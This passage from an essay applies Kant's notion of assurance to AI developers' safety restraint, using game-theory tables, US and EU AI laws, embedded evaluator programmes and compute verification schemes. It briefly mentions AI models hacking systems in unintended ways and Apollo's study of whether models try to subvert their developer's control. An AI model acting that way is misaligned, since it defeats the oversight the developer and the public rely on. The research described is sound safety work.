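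Leaving also does not fulfill anyone's duty to help establish law. An engineer who resigns no longer contributes to L's risks, but she and everyone else remain exposed to them. If fifty careful people left L and then took no further interest, L would be less careful and the public no better protected by law. Bengio also wants them to work on safer AI elsewhere, and Kant would add that they should press for rules that bind the people who took their jobs.

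## What would count as assurance between AI developers

Suppose developer L wants to know whether it can rely on its rival R to finish safety tests before a launch. R could promise to finish them, or L could look at how R has behaved before. Outside inspectors could check R's work, or a government could require the tests and punish R for skipping them. L might sensibly trust any of these, but for Kant only the last, public enforcement, gives the kind of assurance that obliges L to restrain itself in return.

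### Probability and authority

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that backing out would be impossible or would leave the actor worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe that the actor will follow through. A promise that an actor can break without loss is therefore not a commitment.

Kant's standard is different. He requires assurance because nobody should have to restrict himself merely to suit another person's choice, and R's restraint remains R's choice however likely it is. Suppose R has a scrupulous chief executive, and L puts the chance that R will finish its tests at 95%. If R instead had a careless one, but the law required the tests and a regulator caught most violations, L might put the chance at 80%. R is more likely to finish its tests in the first case, but only the second gives L assurance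 in Kant's sense, even though the law doesn't prevent every violation, because the law binds both companies and L has somewhere to complain if R breaks it.

L should still take the 95% into account. If L expects R to wait, it can hardly argue that its own delay would let a careless rival take the lead. A probability estimate can therefore undermine the argument from consequences, even though it gives R no right to demand that L hold back.

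A promise could become lawful assurance if L and R put it in a contract, since a court could then award damages for a breach. But rivals that agree to delay their products risk an antitrust suit, and their contract would not bind a third developer.

The White House accord is a plainer promise, in which the companies said they would try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). President Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Basu notes that the text also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Until such a law or board exists, a company that breaks its promise risks little more than embarrassment.

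This year's voluntary pauses are better evidence than the accord because the companies gave something up to make them. But a company that was able to pause once may not think it can do so again.

### When trust would be enough

Two simple games help show when L needs only good information about R and when it also needs a penalty. In both, each company chooses restraint or racing without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and L's payoff comes first.

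| | R restrains | R races |
|---|---|---|
| **L restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **L races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies do best if both restrain, so L's only reason to race is the fear of restraining alone. If L thinks R will restrain with probability *p*, L's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. These are equal when *p* is one half, so L does better by restraining if it thinks R is more likely than not to do the same.

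In this game, information alone can change what L should do. At *p* = 0.4, racing is better (2.4 against 2.2). If an inspector's report raises *p* to 0.7, restraint is better (3.1 against 2.7).

But racing can also sustain itself. If each company expects the other to race, each does better by racing, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a richer model, in which safety improves at a fixed rate while two firms choose when to advance. In the "pacing" pattern it describes, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety benchmark and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause unless they are already too far beyond the benchmark. But racing remains an equilibrium even if safety improves almost as fast as AI can, so faster safety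 research would not remove the need for assurance.

### When racing pays whatever R does

The second game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | R restrains | R races |
|---|---|---|
| **L restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **L races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here L gains 2 by racing if R holds back, and 1 if R also races. Better information about R cannot help, because L does better by racing whatever it learns. L is most tempted to race when it is sure that R will hold back.

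A penalty can change this: once the expected penalty for racing reaches 2, L no longer gains by racing, even against a rival that restrains. If a regulator detects a quarter of violations, a fine of 8 produces that expected penalty, and a slightly larger fine makes restraint strictly better. If inspectors raised the detection rate to 80%, a fine of 2.5 would be enough. Without a fine, even perfect detection changes the payoffs only if customers or investors punish the company themselves.

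If the expected penalty is too small, say 1.5, L now does better by restraining when R races, but still does better by racing when R restrains. Each company would then hope to be the one that races while the other obeys the rule.

It is unclear which game real developers are playing, and the answer depends partly on how much of the danger they bear themselves. In the model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a firm that always develops unsafely may lose everything it has won. If the chance of that loss is below about 51.5%, mutual racing is the only equilibrium between firms that are either always safe or always unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, mutual racing and mutual safety are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. Above 92.1%, mutual safety is the only equilibrium. With the model's payoffs and a 70% chance of loss, a firm gains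 by being safe if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to be safe too.

Neither table includes harm to the public. Suppose each launch of an untested model does expected harm of 10 to people outside the companies. If both companies race in the assurance game, the expected harm to the public is 20, but L's payoff is still 2. The fine of 8 depends only on what L gains by racing, and would be the same whether the expected harm were 10 or 1,000. So L cannot use either table to work out what it owes the nurse, and a regulator that set fines only to make L and R keep their word to each other might set them far too low.

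### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

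Because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, the state can enforce the promises the company makes there. If L's framework requires three months of tests and L stops after one, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But L writes its own framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. R's framework may also require much less than L's, since SB 53 holds each company to its own rule and doesn't set a common one.

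The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Suppose again that waiting three months would cost L $500 million. Even if the state were certain to catch L, the maximum penalty for one violation would be one five-hundredth of what L saved by launching early. If the chance of detection were 25%, the penalty would have to be $2 billion to offset that saving. The state could penalize L for more than one violation, and L might also fear for its reputation, but the statute does little to stop a company that has decided that racing is worthwhile.

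L may not have to report much, either. The theft of its model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so R and the nurse may never see them. Courts also use sealed evidence, so this secrecy isn't necessarily a flaw, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what officials do with the reports. SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting employees who disclose serious dangers to the authorities. A developer that built a frontier model with less computing power than SB 53's threshold would not be covered, though a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

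New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must register with the state. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, but these reports are also exempt from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026). New York has put more visible effort into enforcement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated team in November, alongside a separate state office that handles registration and incident reports.

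Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. From then on, L will not have to rely only on what R says about itself. But the audits provide assurance only if the state acts when they find problems.

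These laws give L lawful assurance about some things. L can rely on a public authority to make R publish a framework and report certain accidents, so L cannot use R's silence to justify its own. But the laws give L almost no assurance that R will hold back a model that has not passed adequate tests, which is the restraint L cares about most.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a common rule. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply wherever the company is based, so they would cover both L and a rival in Shanghai if both sold their models in Europe.

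These duties under the Act began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine the companies took effect a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly those covering high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. If L had a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A one-in-three chance of that fine would offset the $500 million L saves by launching early. The risk of losing the European market adds to the deterrent.

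Companies still have considerable freedom to choose their methods, but a public body decides whether those methods are good enough. The Act therefore offers more assurance in Kant's sense than any of the American laws. Its main weakness is that it mostly covers models that companies place on the European market, and a developer could do a lot of dangerous work with a model it never sells there.

### Evaluators inside the companies

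In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), who quotes this passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies to be a meaningful check.

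Anthropic began the arrangement in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company, and that it wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees received equipment and office space at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions.

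METR's first results show both the value and the limits of outside review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish that disagreement but could not order Anthropic to act on it.

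On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still give its overall conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. This reason is sensible, but it means that a rival will often be unable to see the evidence it would need to trust the company. A public inspector could avoid the problem by examining the evidence in private and issuing a decision that binds the company.

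OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Altman had also promised employee-like access in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access does not match an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may request redactions. During the six-week pilot, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. If L accepted the same terms, R would learn nothing about L's model from the public report before launch, when R would most want to know. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused.

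Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which the team may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The team may also say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks that the assessors are credible and the work valuable, but that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

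Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that some can speak freely only with approved staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. By December 4, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

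All these arrangements give information but not assurance in Kant's sense, because each company chose its inspectors and set the terms. The information could still be enough for mutual restraint if developers are in something like the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the information would help mainly if a law attached penalties to what the evaluators found.

### Checking agreements between states

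An agreement between the United States and China would have no court above it, so each government would have to check the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides this into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and rule out undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

The work proposes six layers of checks. One uses functions built into AI chips, which could eventually give the most precise results. Two others use devices attached from outside, such as power meters and taps on the network between chips. If the meters imply 10 million hours of chip use in a month but the operator's declared jobs account for only 7 million, the operator has to explain the other 3 million. Inspectors could check the declared jobs by rerunning a sample on physically secured chips and comparing the results.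 The remaining layers rely on people, including whistleblowers, who may be the best hope of finding a data centre that no device monitors.

Much of this equipment is ordinary, but it would be hard to turn it into a system that hostile governments trust. Each would want to be sure that the other had not tampered with the devices and that the devices did not leak its secrets.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to distinguish large training runs from ordinary use of finished models. One promising method is to limit how quickly chips can exchange data, because large training runs usually need much more communication between chips. Such limits are harder to fake than other simple chip measurements, and existing technology could probably support them. But a state could spread training over many small sites, and better algorithms steadily reduce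 the computing needed for a given result. The method also assumes that developers will keep training models roughly as they do now. The paper concludes that checks requiring little access to a rival's systems still need much research.

These methods are better at showing how much computing a developer used than how carefully it tested the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats confirming test results as a separate problem. If a treaty limited only the size of training runs, R could comply fully and still release a model it had barely tested.

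Verification also cannot show what a state would do if it gained a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such a lead to overwhelm them. The United States could send costly signals of its intentions, or it could take steps that would make overwhelming them difficult or impossible. The second option is more reassuring because it relies less on American goodwill. But the United States would still decide for itself which powers to give up, and its adversaries would have no authority to appeal to if it changed its mind.

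A treaty would therefore not give states assurance in Kant's sense, and neither would the league he proposed. But a treaty could do more for companies. If the American and Chinese governments each enforced the same testing rule at home and could check that the other did so, L and a rival R in Shanghai would each answer to a public authority with power over it. L would have to trust the Chinese government to apply the rule honestly, but would no longer have to trust R.
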